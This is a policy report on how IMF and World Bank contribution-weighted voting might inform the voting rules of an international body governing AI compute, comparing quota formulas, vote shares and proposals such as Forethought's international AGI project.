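# Voting by contribution in a compute regime: lessons from the stalled IMF quota reform

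## Background: votes by contribution and the idea of a compute regime

Contribution-weighted voting gives members of an organisation votes in proportion to what they contribute, or to a proxy for their contribution. Shareholders in a company vote this way. Most international organisations give each state one vote. The main exceptions include the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for economic development. The United States and European countries led the creation of both at the end of the Second World War, and the United States still has the largest share of votes in each.

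Anyone setting up an international body to govern compute would face the same choice of voting rule. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A few countries supply nearly all of the hardware. If votes followed contribution, those countries could claim the position that the largest creditors hold at the IMF.

### How an IMF member gets its votes

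Every IMF member has a quota, the sum it subscribes to the organisation. The IMF states quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its unit of account, valued against a basket of five major currencies. In April 2025 one SDR was worth about $1.36. According to the IMF's *Resources* page, the quotas of its 191 members total SDR 476 billion (about $646 billion) and are the main source of the money it lends. The IMF bases each quota broadly on the member's position in the world economy, using a formula as a guide.

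A member receives one vote for each SDR 100,000 of quota. It also receives an equal share of the basic votes, regardless of its contribution. The treaty text, as the Irish Statute Book reproduces it, sets basic votes at 5.502 percent of all votes, a figure that dates from a 2008 IMF reform. Because the treaty fixes a percentage, basic votes increase automatically whenever quotas do. Each member currently has 1,452 basic votes.

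The IMF's *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025) and the appendices published with it list each member's vote total for 30 April 2025. Subtracting the 1,452 basic votes from a member's total gives its quota, and so its quota share (its percentage of all quotas). A member's vote share is its percentage of all votes, including basic votes.

| Member | Quota (SDR billion) | Quota share (%) | Votes | Vote share (%) |
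|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82.99 | 17.42 | 831,394 | 16.49 |
| Japan | 30.82 | 6.47 | 309,657 | 6.14 |
| China | 30.48 | 6.40 | 306,281 | 6.08 |
| Germany | 26.63 | 5.59 | 267,796 | 5.31 |
| India | 13.11 | 2.75 | 132,596 | 2.63 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | 0.015 | 0.003 | 1,600 | 0.03 |

São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off central Africa, borrowed about SDR 4 million from the IMF in the year to April 2025. Its quota gives it only 148 votes, and more than nine-tenths of its votes are basic votes. The United States has a quota about 5,600 times as large as São Tomé's but only about 520 times as many votes. Basic votes therefore greatly increase the smallest members' relative weight, but reduce the United States' share of the vote by less than one percentage point.

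The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, the treaty drawn up at Bretton Woods in 1944, listed initial quotas totalling $8.8 billion. The United States was to have $2.75 billion, or 31 percent, China 6.25 percent and India 4.5 percent. The list included the Soviet Union, which never joined. The American share has since fallen by almost half, China's is nearly the same as in 1944, and India's is well below its original level.

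### Four jobs for one number

The Diriyah Guiding Principles, a statement on voting reform that the IMF (2026) published in April, list what quotas do. A quota determines how much a member must contribute and, together with basic votes, the member's voting power. It guides decisions on how much the member can borrow. It also fixes the member's share of any general allocation of SDRs, a reserve asset that governments can exchange for hard currency.

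Of the quota's functions, it governs borrowing least strictly. Normal lending limits are multiples of quota, but the IMF can exceed them. For example, Argentina drew SDR 9.76 billion in the year to April 2025, about three times its quota. SDR allocations follow quotas exactly. In August 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the IMF distributed SDR 456.5 billion, its largest allocation to date. At the quota shares in the table, about SDR 80 billion of that would go to the United States and about SDR 14 million to São Tomé.

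Because quotas serve four functions, members cannot bargain over votes alone. Suppose India's quota share rose by one percentage point, with total quotas unchanged. India would owe the IMF roughly SDR 4.8 billion more and gain about 47,600 votes. Its normal borrowing limit would rise, and it would receive about SDR 4.6 billion more from another allocation the size of the one in 2021. Other members together would lose the same amounts of voting power and allocation, since shares add up to 100 percent. They would also disagree about which loss mattered. A rich state that never expects to borrow cares mostly about its votes, a state with fragile finances has reason to care about access to loans, and a legislature may look first at the added contribution.

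In IMF politics, it matters a great deal whether a reform enlarges the organisation or redistributes its quota shares. An equal percentage increase for every member raises the IMF's resources without changing anyone's share, while a realignment raises some members' shares by lowering others'. The IMF considers both in its general review of quotas, which the treaty requires at least every five years. Of the sixteen reviews completed so far, seven ended with no overall increase, and nine produced increases of between 31 and 100 percent.

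Governments also provide money to the IMF outside their quotas. Forty participants have promised it a further SDR 364 billion in credit through a standing arrangement called the New Arrangements to Borrow. Those promises do not add to anyone's quota, so they earn no additional votes in the IMF's ordinary decisions. Voting by contribution at the IMF therefore counts only one kind of contribution, which the members chose.

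### Who casts the votes

The IMF's highest body is its Board of Governors. Each member appoints one governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, and the governors normally meet once a year. The governors hold all the IMF's powers but delegate most of them to the Executive Board, which has 25 directors, meets several times a week and is chaired by the managing director. The Executive Board approves loans and runs the IMF's daily business.

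Both boards use weighted votes, but the smaller one has few seats. Seven members each elect their own director: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia. The other members share directors. India's director also represents Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka. São Tomé shares a director with 16 other African states, among them Ethiopia, Kenya and Sudan, and that director casts 1.40 percent of the total vote for all 17. Three directors represent 45 African states and together cast 4.63 percent, less than Germany alone. In November 2024 the IMF added a twenty-fifth seat to this board, for sub-Saharan Africa, which gave the region another director but no more votes.

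To change quotas, the Executive Board first agrees a proposal by a majority of votes cast. The governors must then approve it with 85 percent of total voting power, a threshold that lets the United States block any change by itself. Each member must then formally consent to its own quota increase, which in some states requires a vote of the legislature, and pay for it. The governors may add a further condition, such as a minimum level of consent from members before any increase can take effect.

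### Votes as shares at the World Bank

The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, resembles a company more closely. Members subscribe to its capital and receive votes according to the shares they hold. The World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* gives figures for April 2026 that fit a rule of one vote for each share of $100,000 (in 1944 dollars), plus 857 votes for every member. The United States holds 465,462 shares and has 466,319 votes, while São Tomé holds 705 shares and has 1,562 votes. The votes given equally to all members make up about 5.55 percent of the total, nearly the same proportion as at the IMF.

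The resulting distribution of votes is similar too. The United States has 15.98 percent, Japan 6.88, China 5.75, Germany 4.09, India 2.95 and São Tomé 0.05. The Bank also has a board of governors and a smaller board of executive directors, on which most members share a seat.

The two organisations differ in what a member gives and gets for its votes. An IMF member pays its whole quota. Under the charter text in the *Bretton Woods Agreement Act*, the Bank can use only a fifth of a member's subscription for ordinary operations. It can call on the other four-fifths only if it needs the money to meet its own obligations, so most of the contribution behind a vote at the Bank is a guarantee that it may never use. A country's shareholding also does not determine how much it can borrow. China is the third-largest shareholder and still borrows, while the United States, the largest, does not.

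Separating votes from borrowing removes one source of dispute, though not the central one. When the Bank issues new capital, each member has the right to buy enough to keep its percentage, but none has to buy any. A country that wants a larger share therefore needs other members to buy less than their full portion, or a special agreement among the members. The Bank's voting shares have also proved difficult to change. *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report for members of the US Congress, makes the same observation about international lenders generally. It puts China's share of world output at 3.6 percent in 2000 and 17.7 percent in 2024. The 2024 figure is about three times China's vote share at either institution.

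### What a compute regime would decide

In this report, a compute regime means an international arrangement that would make binding decisions on AI chips or compute. No such regime exists. Governments regulate compute individually, by restricting chip exports to rival countries, subsidising factories at home and paying for computing time for favoured users.

The case for governing compute rests largely on the fact that it is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that software, data and trained models are easy to copy, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Outsiders can detect such a data centre, and a supplier can refuse to sell to it. Chips can also be counted, which helps regulators and would make compute a tempting basis for voting weights,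 since a weight needs a number that members can check.

Four kinds of decision would probably matter most. The first concerns export licences. A government that controls chip exports now decides alone who may buy the chips, and a regime could subject that decision to a common rule or a vote. It could also allocate scarce chips, reserving some for countries or uses that the market would leave out. Sastry and colleagues discuss this kind of redistribution across countries, along with a joint international AI project.

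A regime might also limit large training runs. The same paper describes a "compute cap", a physical restriction on how chips connect to one another, which would make it hard to assemble a very large cluster. It also describes multiparty control, under which a risky training run could go ahead only if several parties agreed. Limits would require inspections, or some substitute for them. An international registry would record where chips were, cloud companies would report heavy use, and inspectors could compare the records with what they found in a data centre. Sastry and colleagues present these measures as options, not as a programme, and disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

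Each of these decisions would affect some places more than others, because the work of making AI chips is divided among a few of them. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, and South Korea's Samsung is a smaller rival. The fast memory stacked beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Manufacturers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Japan supplies many of the specialised materials and other tools. China designs and manufactures AI chips of its own, but without access to ASML's EUV machines.

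A supplier state is one whose firms control a hard-to-replace step in this chain. An importing state depends on buying the chips or renting the compute. The Netherlands is both, because it controls the lithography machines but has to buy its AI chips from abroad. Taiwan, which controls the fabrication step, is a member of neither the IMF nor the World Bank because both recognise the government in Beijing as China's representative, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Asian Development Bank, a regional lender, includes Taiwan as "Taipei, China". A regime that gave votes for chip fabrication would have to settle Taiwan's status before it could count those votes.

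An IMF quota is a payment that a government makes to a common fund, whereas chips are mostly made and owned by private companies. A state could therefore earn votes for its chip industry without contributing anything. The regime's designers could require actual contributions, such as chips set aside for common use, but votes would then reflect those contributions rather than industrial strength.

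The IMF's experience shows how hard it can be to change voting weights once they are set. In 2010 its governors agreed to shift votes towards emerging and developing economies, the IMF's term for members outside the advanced economies, including China, India and Brazil. The change did not take effect until January 2016 because the US Congress withheld its approval for more than five years, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. Anyone designing a compute regime would have to decide whether to weight votes, by what measure, with what majorities, and how the weights could later change. Each choice raises the question of whether votes based on chip production or compute would produce the same entrenchment, with today's suppliers using their votes to keep their vote share, or the advantage it is based on, from shrinking.

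## Deciding whether votes should follow contribution at all

A compute regime could avoid measuring contributions by giving each member one vote. Supplier states would probably object, because they would be transferring a power they now hold to a body in which they had only a few votes. Importing states would object to votes weighted by contribution, because the regime could then bind them while giving them almost no say.

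### How existing organisations vote

*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) compares 18 bodies, from the United Nations Security Council to the physics laboratory CERN. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, wrote it as background for designing an international AI project.

Four of the 18 weight their members' votes: the IMF, the World Bank, the satellite operator Intelsat and ITER, a joint project to build an experimental fusion reactor. Forethought also cites a dataset of 266 organisations from the decades after the Second World War. About 45 percent of them decided by majority among equal members, 35 percent by unanimity and 20 percent by weighted votes.

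Weighted voting is most common in development banks and in organisations that manage trade in a commodity. The commodity organisations adopted it after the First World War. Forethought, drawing on a 1980 article by the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, explains that they had narrow functions and could easily weight votes by each member's exports or imports. An agreement confined to trade in AI chips might share both features.

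Zamora also observed that organisations with weighted voting tend to require special majorities for more of their decisions, and to set those majorities higher. ITER goes further by requiring unanimity to set its budget, admit members or change how they share costs. The European Union contributes 45.6 percent and has votes in proportion, while China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1 percent each, but the EU's extra votes make no difference on those questions.

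The comparison is a rough guide. Its author spent about 20 hours on it, claims no expertise and took much of the information from conversations with language models. It gives two founding dates for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1946 and 1957. Some of its classifications are debatable, such as counting the Council of the EU as unweighted when most Council decisions need the support of states with 65 percent of the EU's population. Its list of the strengths and weaknesses of each voting rule comes from theory, not measured results.

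### The case for weighting

The main argument for weighting votes is that states able to act alone will otherwise stay out. In a regime of 190 equal members, the United States would have about half a percent of the vote on chip exports that it now controls alone. Forethought gives two examples of what can happen without weighted votes. The United States refused to join the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to obtain them. The International Trade Organization, planned in the 1940s, never came into being, which Forethought attributes to the lack of votes weighted towards Western powers. American politicians had other objections to both bodies, so neither case shows that weighted votes would have been enough.

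Powerful states sometimes accept equal votes. Western governments joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that survived the failed organisation, because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and members could easily withdraw. They also accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly after making sure that its resolutions would not be binding. A compute regime would exist to make binding decisions, so these examples give little reason to expect powerful states to accept equal votes in one. A veto can also reassure a powerful state without giving it extra votes. It protects that state from rules it dislikes but does not help anyone pass a rule, and Forethought describes the Security Council, where five states have vetoes, as gridlocked by default.

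Supporters of weighting also argue that those who bear the losses from a decision should have more say in it. If a regime voted to reserve a tenth of all new AI chips for poorer countries at a reduced price, chip companies and their home states would bear the loss, and with equal votes the beneficiaries could easily outvote them. But when a regime refuses an export licence, the seller loses one customer, while the buyer may lose its only source of the technology. The argument therefore supports extra votes for suppliers when the regime redistributes chips, and for importers when it refuses export licences.

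Finally, a decision has no effect unless capable states carry it out. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met international safety standards. According to Belfield, the agreement would need the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those five declined to enforce a decision on exports, the other members' votes would not matter. Inspections depend instead on whichever state has the data centre, and that state may have very few votes.

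### The case against weighting

Weighted votes can bind states to rules they had no real part in making. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). By that standard, a country without a chip industry has as strong a claim to a vote as one with several chip factories.

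Importing states already live under decisions on which they have no vote. American export controls, for example, affect buyers all over the world, and a small share of the vote would be better than none. But a government that the United States refuses to supply can protest and look for chips elsewhere, whereas a member of the regime would have promised to accept the result. A small vote is worth that promise only if it comes with something more, such as assured access to chips or a realistic chance of forming a blocking minority.

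Weak states may also be less willing to comply under weighted voting. Forethought lists lower compliance among its drawbacks and high compliance among the advantages of unanimity. This is plausible, since a government that expects to lose every vote has less reason to report its data centres honestly or to welcome inspectors. However, Forethought also quotes Zamora's finding that the most efficient economic organisations were the least democratic ones and also those that worked with the most consensus. Zamora put this down partly to well-defined functions, objective criteria and competent staff, so weighting may have contributed little.

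A regime could also enforce compliance by withholding chips. Belfield argues that this would work because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations soon make old ones uncompetitive, so buyers must keep buying new ones. But he accepts that it would also encourage smuggling, methods that need less compute, and attempts to build rival chip industries. Withholding chips is therefore most effective at the start, and each refusal gives the excluded state more reason to find another source.

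A more lasting objection is that weighting can let members keep power they gained from a past advantage. Forethought quotes a criticism that World Bank members' shares closely matched what they paid in when the Bank began, but that some large shareholders, especially the United States, now have influence out of proportion to their current costs. In a compute regime, a state might gain votes because its companies led the industry in the year of signing, and keep them after those companies lost their lead. Regularly revising the weights is the obvious remedy, but revisions can be delayed. The IMF has regular reviews, and its members still waited more than five years for the 2010 reform to take effect.

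Equal votes do not necessarily protect weaker states either. GATT's members had equal votes, but when some resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the largest trading powers withdrew from the treaty and signed a new one, which created the World Trade Organization. Any country that wanted to keep its trading rights with them had to sign it too. States that control most of the chip supply could do much the same to a regime that outvoted them.

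A designer does not have to choose between pure equality and pure weighting, because a body can give its members very unequal votes and still protect the smaller ones by requiring a large majority for the decisions that matter most to them. According to Forethought's summary of an analysis by Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, two American law professors, raising the majority needed for a decision means that fewer states can be outvoted but makes agreement harder to reach.

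### Forethought's proposal for an AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) combines unequal votes with special majorities in this way. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Governments would jointly own an organisation, modelled on Intelsat, that hired one or more companies to build AGI. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The author presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

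The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would invest in proportion to its equity, and votes would follow equity.

| Holder | Share of equity (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Invests in proportion |
| Eight other founders, together | 15 | Invest in proportion |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23 | Can buy in stages; only countries receive votes |
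| Countries in good standing | 10 | Half divided equally among countries, half by population |

To be in good standing, a country would have to avoid attacking members and training very large models without permission. The project would vote on which countries qualified.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These include what values and limits to build into the AI, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run a copy.

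The United States could block any major decision, because the other holders have at most 48 percent of the votes. To pass one, it would need nearly 15 percentage points more. Support from all eight other founders would bring the total to 67 percent, just over the threshold. If one founder of average size dissented, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group.

The smaller founders would get most of their power from the second test for major decisions, which counts founders. Any four could block a major decision, although four of average size would have only about 7.5 percent of the equity. But the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits this test and requires only two-thirds of the vote.

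The ban on votes for companies makes that omission more serious. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on offer, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5 percent of those votes. The draft does not settle whether the threshold counts only voting equity. If it did, the United States could pass major decisions alone, including amendments to the treaty.

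The author defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility. The United States already dominates AI, and without an international project it would likely continue to do so through private companies or a partnership between them and the government. The author acknowledges that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". In return, other countries would share the costs and gain some control over the most important decisions. The author concedes that the group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

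The strength of this argument depends on whether the other founders could bargain for more. The proposal lists threats they might make, such as refusing to supply lithography machines or selling to China instead. If those threats are credible, 15 percent shared among eight countries looks like a poor bargain. Belfield agrees that the allies have leverage because America needs their chip industries, but doubts they could press it very far, since the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence.

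Forethought's proposal would restrain the largest member with physical and technical controls as well as votes. Half the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would keep part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. These measures are meant for the case where the American government seizes the project after it succeeds. A compute regime would face a similar problem, because a state with the chips on its territory can ignore a vote it loses.

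These votes would be based on equity, not compute. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be founders because the chip industry depends on them, but each would have votes only in proportion to its investment. ASML's monopoly would give the Netherlands a seat and a say when founders are counted, but no larger share of the votes based on equity. Taiwan would not be a founder, because the author wants to improve the chances that China will join, but it could buy equity later. If members got votes for manufacturing chips, Taiwan would probably be one of the largest members.

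### Voting rules in other proposals

Belfield considers three voting rules for a joint AI project led by the United States: consensus, one vote for each state, and votes weighted by funding, as at the IMF. Belfield thinks all three could cause gridlock or allow the American government to be outvoted, and that the United States would more likely make the decisions and consult its allies, who could leave if they were unhappy. The objection is weaker against Forethought's plan, in which no coalition could outvote the United States. But if the United States can expect to make the decisions anyway, it has little reason to accept a rule that lets four smaller founders block them.

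Some proposals give control to supplier states by limiting who takes part. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes capping the world's output of high-performance chips. Producers such as the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would divide the permitted output among their manufacturers, coordinating through a treaty or a "Chip Producers Alliance". Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would also depend on a few suppliers. Belfield expects critics to compare it with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they say unfairly allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others. Large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits.

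*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an International Compute Governance Consortium with much wider membership, backed by the G7 and open to all countries. Its members would govern it together, but the paper does not specify how they would vote. The consortium would start by collecting information and writing standards, for which a voting rule matters less. It might later lead to an organisation that controlled access to compute, and members would then have to agree on a voting rule. The consortium's planned register of large computing clusters, with their owners, locations and capacity, would supply much of the data needed to weight votes by compute.

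Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European AI laboratory in which contribution helps determine whether a country votes at all. Full members would pay substantially more than partial members and would receive voting rights and access to the most sensitive work. Strategic decisions could require a special majority both of all full members and of the founders, much like the double test in Forethought's plan. Guerreschi's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposes an assembly to negotiate an AI treaty, with votes weighted at first by population and GDP. That would give India, for example, far more influence than its share of the chip industry would.

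The United Nations emphasizes including every country. At the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors to give countries a basic level of computing power. Someone else will have to carry out the plan because Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

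The UN already has a forum for such talks, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all 193 member states have a seat (UN News, 2025). The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Powerful states can more easily accept giving every country a seat in a discussion than an equal vote on binding rules. If the new framework included limits on chips or training runs, governments would have to decide whether equal membership also meant equal votes.

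A limited search found no detailed proposal to weight votes by compute or chip production, though it could easily have missed one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international plans for governing compute as conceptual or in early negotiation, and dependent on technology that is not yet reliable enough, such as meters built into chips.

Weighting votes by compute would distribute them more unevenly than the IMF does. The United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). If votes followed that figure exactly, the United States alone could pass any decision that needed a simple majority or two-thirds of the vote. Dividing 5.5 percent of votes equally among members, as the IMF does, would reduce the American share only to about 71 percent.

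## Choosing what counts as a contribution

The choice of measure largely determines who leads the regime. Weighting votes by compute would favour the United States. Weighting them by fabrication of advanced AI chips would give nearly all of them to Taiwan, and weighting them by production of EUV lithography machines would give them all to the Netherlands. The IMF has a milder form of this problem. Its members agree that quotas should reflect a country's position in the world economy, but they have argued for decades about how to measure it.

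### The IMF's quota formula

The IMF's treaty does not prescribe a method for setting quotas. Since 2008 the IMF has used a formula with four variables as a guide. G20 Brazil's *IMF Quota Share Realignment* (2024), a note for a working group of the G20 economies, gives it in full:

Calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The IMF enters each variable as the country's share of the total for all members.

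- GDP is a three-year average of output. Output at market exchange rates makes up 60 percent of it, and output at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries, makes up 40 percent.
- Openness is a five-year average of the payments a country makes abroad plus those it receives, for goods, services, income and transfers.
- Variability shows how far a country's receipts from abroad and net capital flows stray from their trend over 13 years.
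- Reserves are the government's average holdings of foreign currency, gold and SDRs over a year.

The IMF's notes on its quota data give the same blend for GDP and the same averaging periods for GDP and openness.

Suppose a country has 5 percent of members' GDP, 8 percent of openness, 6 percent of variability and 10 percent of reserves. Its result before the exponent is 2.5 + 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.5, or 6.3 percent.

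The IMF then raises every member's result to the power of 0.95 and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The exponent narrows the gaps between members, so a result 100 times as large as another becomes about 79 times as large. *A Challenging Imperative*, a Boston University report on quota reform (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025), cites an IMF calculation that the exponent lowers the shares of the eight largest members and raises everyone else's. The invented country would be one of the eight, so it would get slightly less than 6.3 percent.

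### Who gains from each variable

Each variable has a rationale based on the purposes of quotas. In 2001 the IMF described GDP as the main measure of a member's capacity to provide money, openness as a sign of integration into the world economy, and variability as an indicator of vulnerability. Each variable also benefits some members and disadvantages others, and members know which variables help or hurt them.

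The dispute over GDP is about whether to convert it at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP). Haircuts, rents and other things that countries do not trade cost less where wages are low, so market rates make poor economies look smaller than they are. PPP raises the measured output of 142 of the 190 members that Colodenco and colleagues examined. It roughly doubles the share of emerging Asia outside China but makes little difference to China, which has 18.3 percent of output at market rates and 19.1 percent at PPP. Supporters of market rates argue that they are a better guide to financial weight because countries pay each other at those rates.

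Openness mostly benefits rich trading economies, because it counts gross flows. A factory that imports $90 of parts and exports a $100 product adds $190 to its country's openness but only $10 to its GDP. For Luxembourg, openness accounts for 70 percent of the calculated share and GDP for 5 percent. Critics have proposed counting only value added, or capping openness in relation to GDP. The variable also includes trade between countries that share the euro. Defenders of the variable argue that trade within a currency union is evidence of deep integration, and so far they have kept the variable as it is.

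Variability has the weakest technical case. IMF studies in 2013 and 2014 found no link between it and countries' need for loans, and it follows openness so closely that it adds little information. Members still could not agree to drop it, partly because they disagreed about which variable should receive its weight. Moving the weight to openness would help small, rich, open economies, while moving it to GDP would help large emerging ones. Dropping variability would also lower the calculated shares of many poorer countries, since it makes up 21 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's calculated share but has only a 15 percent weight in the formula.

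Counting reserves favours China, which holds 26.4 percent of the world total, compared with Japan's 10.4 percent. A government can also increase its reserves by buying foreign currency. But reserves have a weight of only 5 percent in the formula, so gaining ten percentage points of the world's reserves would add just half a point to a country's calculated quota share before the exponent is applied. This makes buying reserves an expensive way to gain votes.

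Some members want to add a fifth variable for voluntary contributions, such as loans that governments promise outside their quotas. According to G20 Brazil, several others strongly oppose this. Such a variable would reward states that can afford to lend more, whatever the size of their economies.

### Fitting the formula to the result

The IMF's first quota formula was written after the political bargain it was supposed to guide. Colodenco and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that the IMF's founders considered national income, reserves, trade and export fluctuations, then chose variables and weights that reproduced the quota shares the major powers had already agreed on.

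Actual quotas still differ from those the formula produces. The formula gives the United States a share of 14.8 percent, but its actual share is 17.4 percent. When quotas rise, members can distribute the increase in proportion to existing quotas, by the formula, or through special arrangements. On average, members have distributed about 70 percent of past increases in proportion to existing quotas. In 2010, they distributed 60 percent of the increase by the formula and 40 percent through special arrangements based mostly on GDP. The formula was only two years old, but members judged that it could not deliver the shift in shares they wanted.

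For the seventeenth general review of quotas, Colodenco and colleagues calculated what would happen if the IMF reassigned all quotas using the current formula, and tested 17 alternatives. The table compares the current formula with the one they recommend.

| Share of all quotas (%) | Actual | Current formula | Recommended formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| Euro area and United Kingdom | 26.5 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
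| Japan | 6.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| China | 6.4 | 14.6 | 14.8 |
| Other emerging and developing economies | 32.0 | 31.8 | 36.2 |

Applying the current formula would more than double China's share but slightly reduce the combined share of the other emerging and developing economies. The share of the poorest quarter of members would fall from 3.4 to 2.9 percent. Those countries have grown slowly, so an up-to-date economic measure lowers their share. The United States would have 13.99 percent of the votes, including basic votes, which is too few to block by itself a decision that requires 85 percent.

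Colodenco and colleagues recommend a formula that gives GDP a weight of 85 percent and variability 15 percent, with an exponent of 0.903. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, in *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, report that its GDP measure is 55 percent GDP at market rates and 45 percent GDP at PPP. Colodenco and colleagues had ruled out any formula that took the veto from the United States or the European group, or that gave China one, because the members with vetoes would reject it. Under their formula, the United States has 15.03 percent of the votes, just above the 15 percent veto threshold, and China has 14.04 percent.

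These constraints explain some odd features of the recommended formula. It keeps variability, which its proponents regard as a poor measure of vulnerability, because dropping it from the current formula would have given China a veto. The stronger exponent also limits China's share. As in the 1940s, the formula was designed to produce a required result, but this time its proponents explain the constraints openly.

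The simulation also assumes a complete redistribution, whereas the IMF normally applies the formula only to new quotas. If members increased total quotas by 50 percent, as they did in 2023, and distributed all the new quotas by the current formula, China's quota share would rise from 6.4 to about 9.1 percent. The United States would fall to about 16.5 percent of quotas and 15.7 percent of votes, enough to keep its veto. Members may therefore accept a formula applied in stages even if applying it all at once is politically impossible.

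### Measures of compute

The designers of a compute regime could also combine several variables, but these would be much less correlated than the IMF's. A country with a large GDP usually has a large share of world trade too, but the leading chip fabricator has a small share of the world's compute, and the only maker of EUV machines fabricates no leading AI chips.

No single public dataset covers the whole industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips have ended up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns them.

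Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* tracks four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one Chinese designer, Huawei. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That would give the four American companies more than 96 percent of the five companies' total output.

Two broader counts are useful for comparison. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* gives the insurer Allianz Trade's count of data centres, and World Trade Atlas gives trade statistics for all chips.

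| Measure | Largest approximate shares | Date | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication of leading AI chips | Taiwan, nearly all | 2026 report | No exact national share; follows the company, not each factory's location |
| AI chip design, by computing power | United States, over 96%; China, under 4% | 2026 estimate | Five largest designers only; not a measure of revenue |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands, 100% | 2026 | Excludes older types of machine |
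| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and United States | 2026 | No current national shares found |
| Compute by location | United States, 72%; China, 10% | Acquired since 2022, published October 2026 | Depends on customs data; hidden chips are uncertain |
| Compute by owner | United States, at least 71%; China, just over 5% | End of 2025 | American figure covers five companies; Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips |
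| Number of data centres | United States, 45% | 2026 | Ignores size |
| Exports of all integrated circuits | "Other Asia", 23.9%; China, 17.6%; South Korea, 17.2% | 2024 | Includes ordinary chips; Taiwan has no separate entry |
| Money paid in | United States, 17.4%; Japan, 6.5%; China, 6.4% | April 2025 | IMF quotas, as an example |

Designers can change which member leads by choosing a different category from the table. The American share runs from almost nothing for fabrication to over 96 percent for design. That share also depends on what the regime counts within each category, since the United States has 45 percent of the world's data centres but 72 percent of its AI compute.

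Revenue would be an awkward measure of chip design because sales figures would miss the many chips that Google designs and installs in its own data centres. Fabrication and memory are hard to combine because they come in different units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* counts fabrication in wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, but measures memory in dollars. A formula could avoid this problem by converting each into a share of the world total, as the IMF does, but members would then argue over how to weight the shares.

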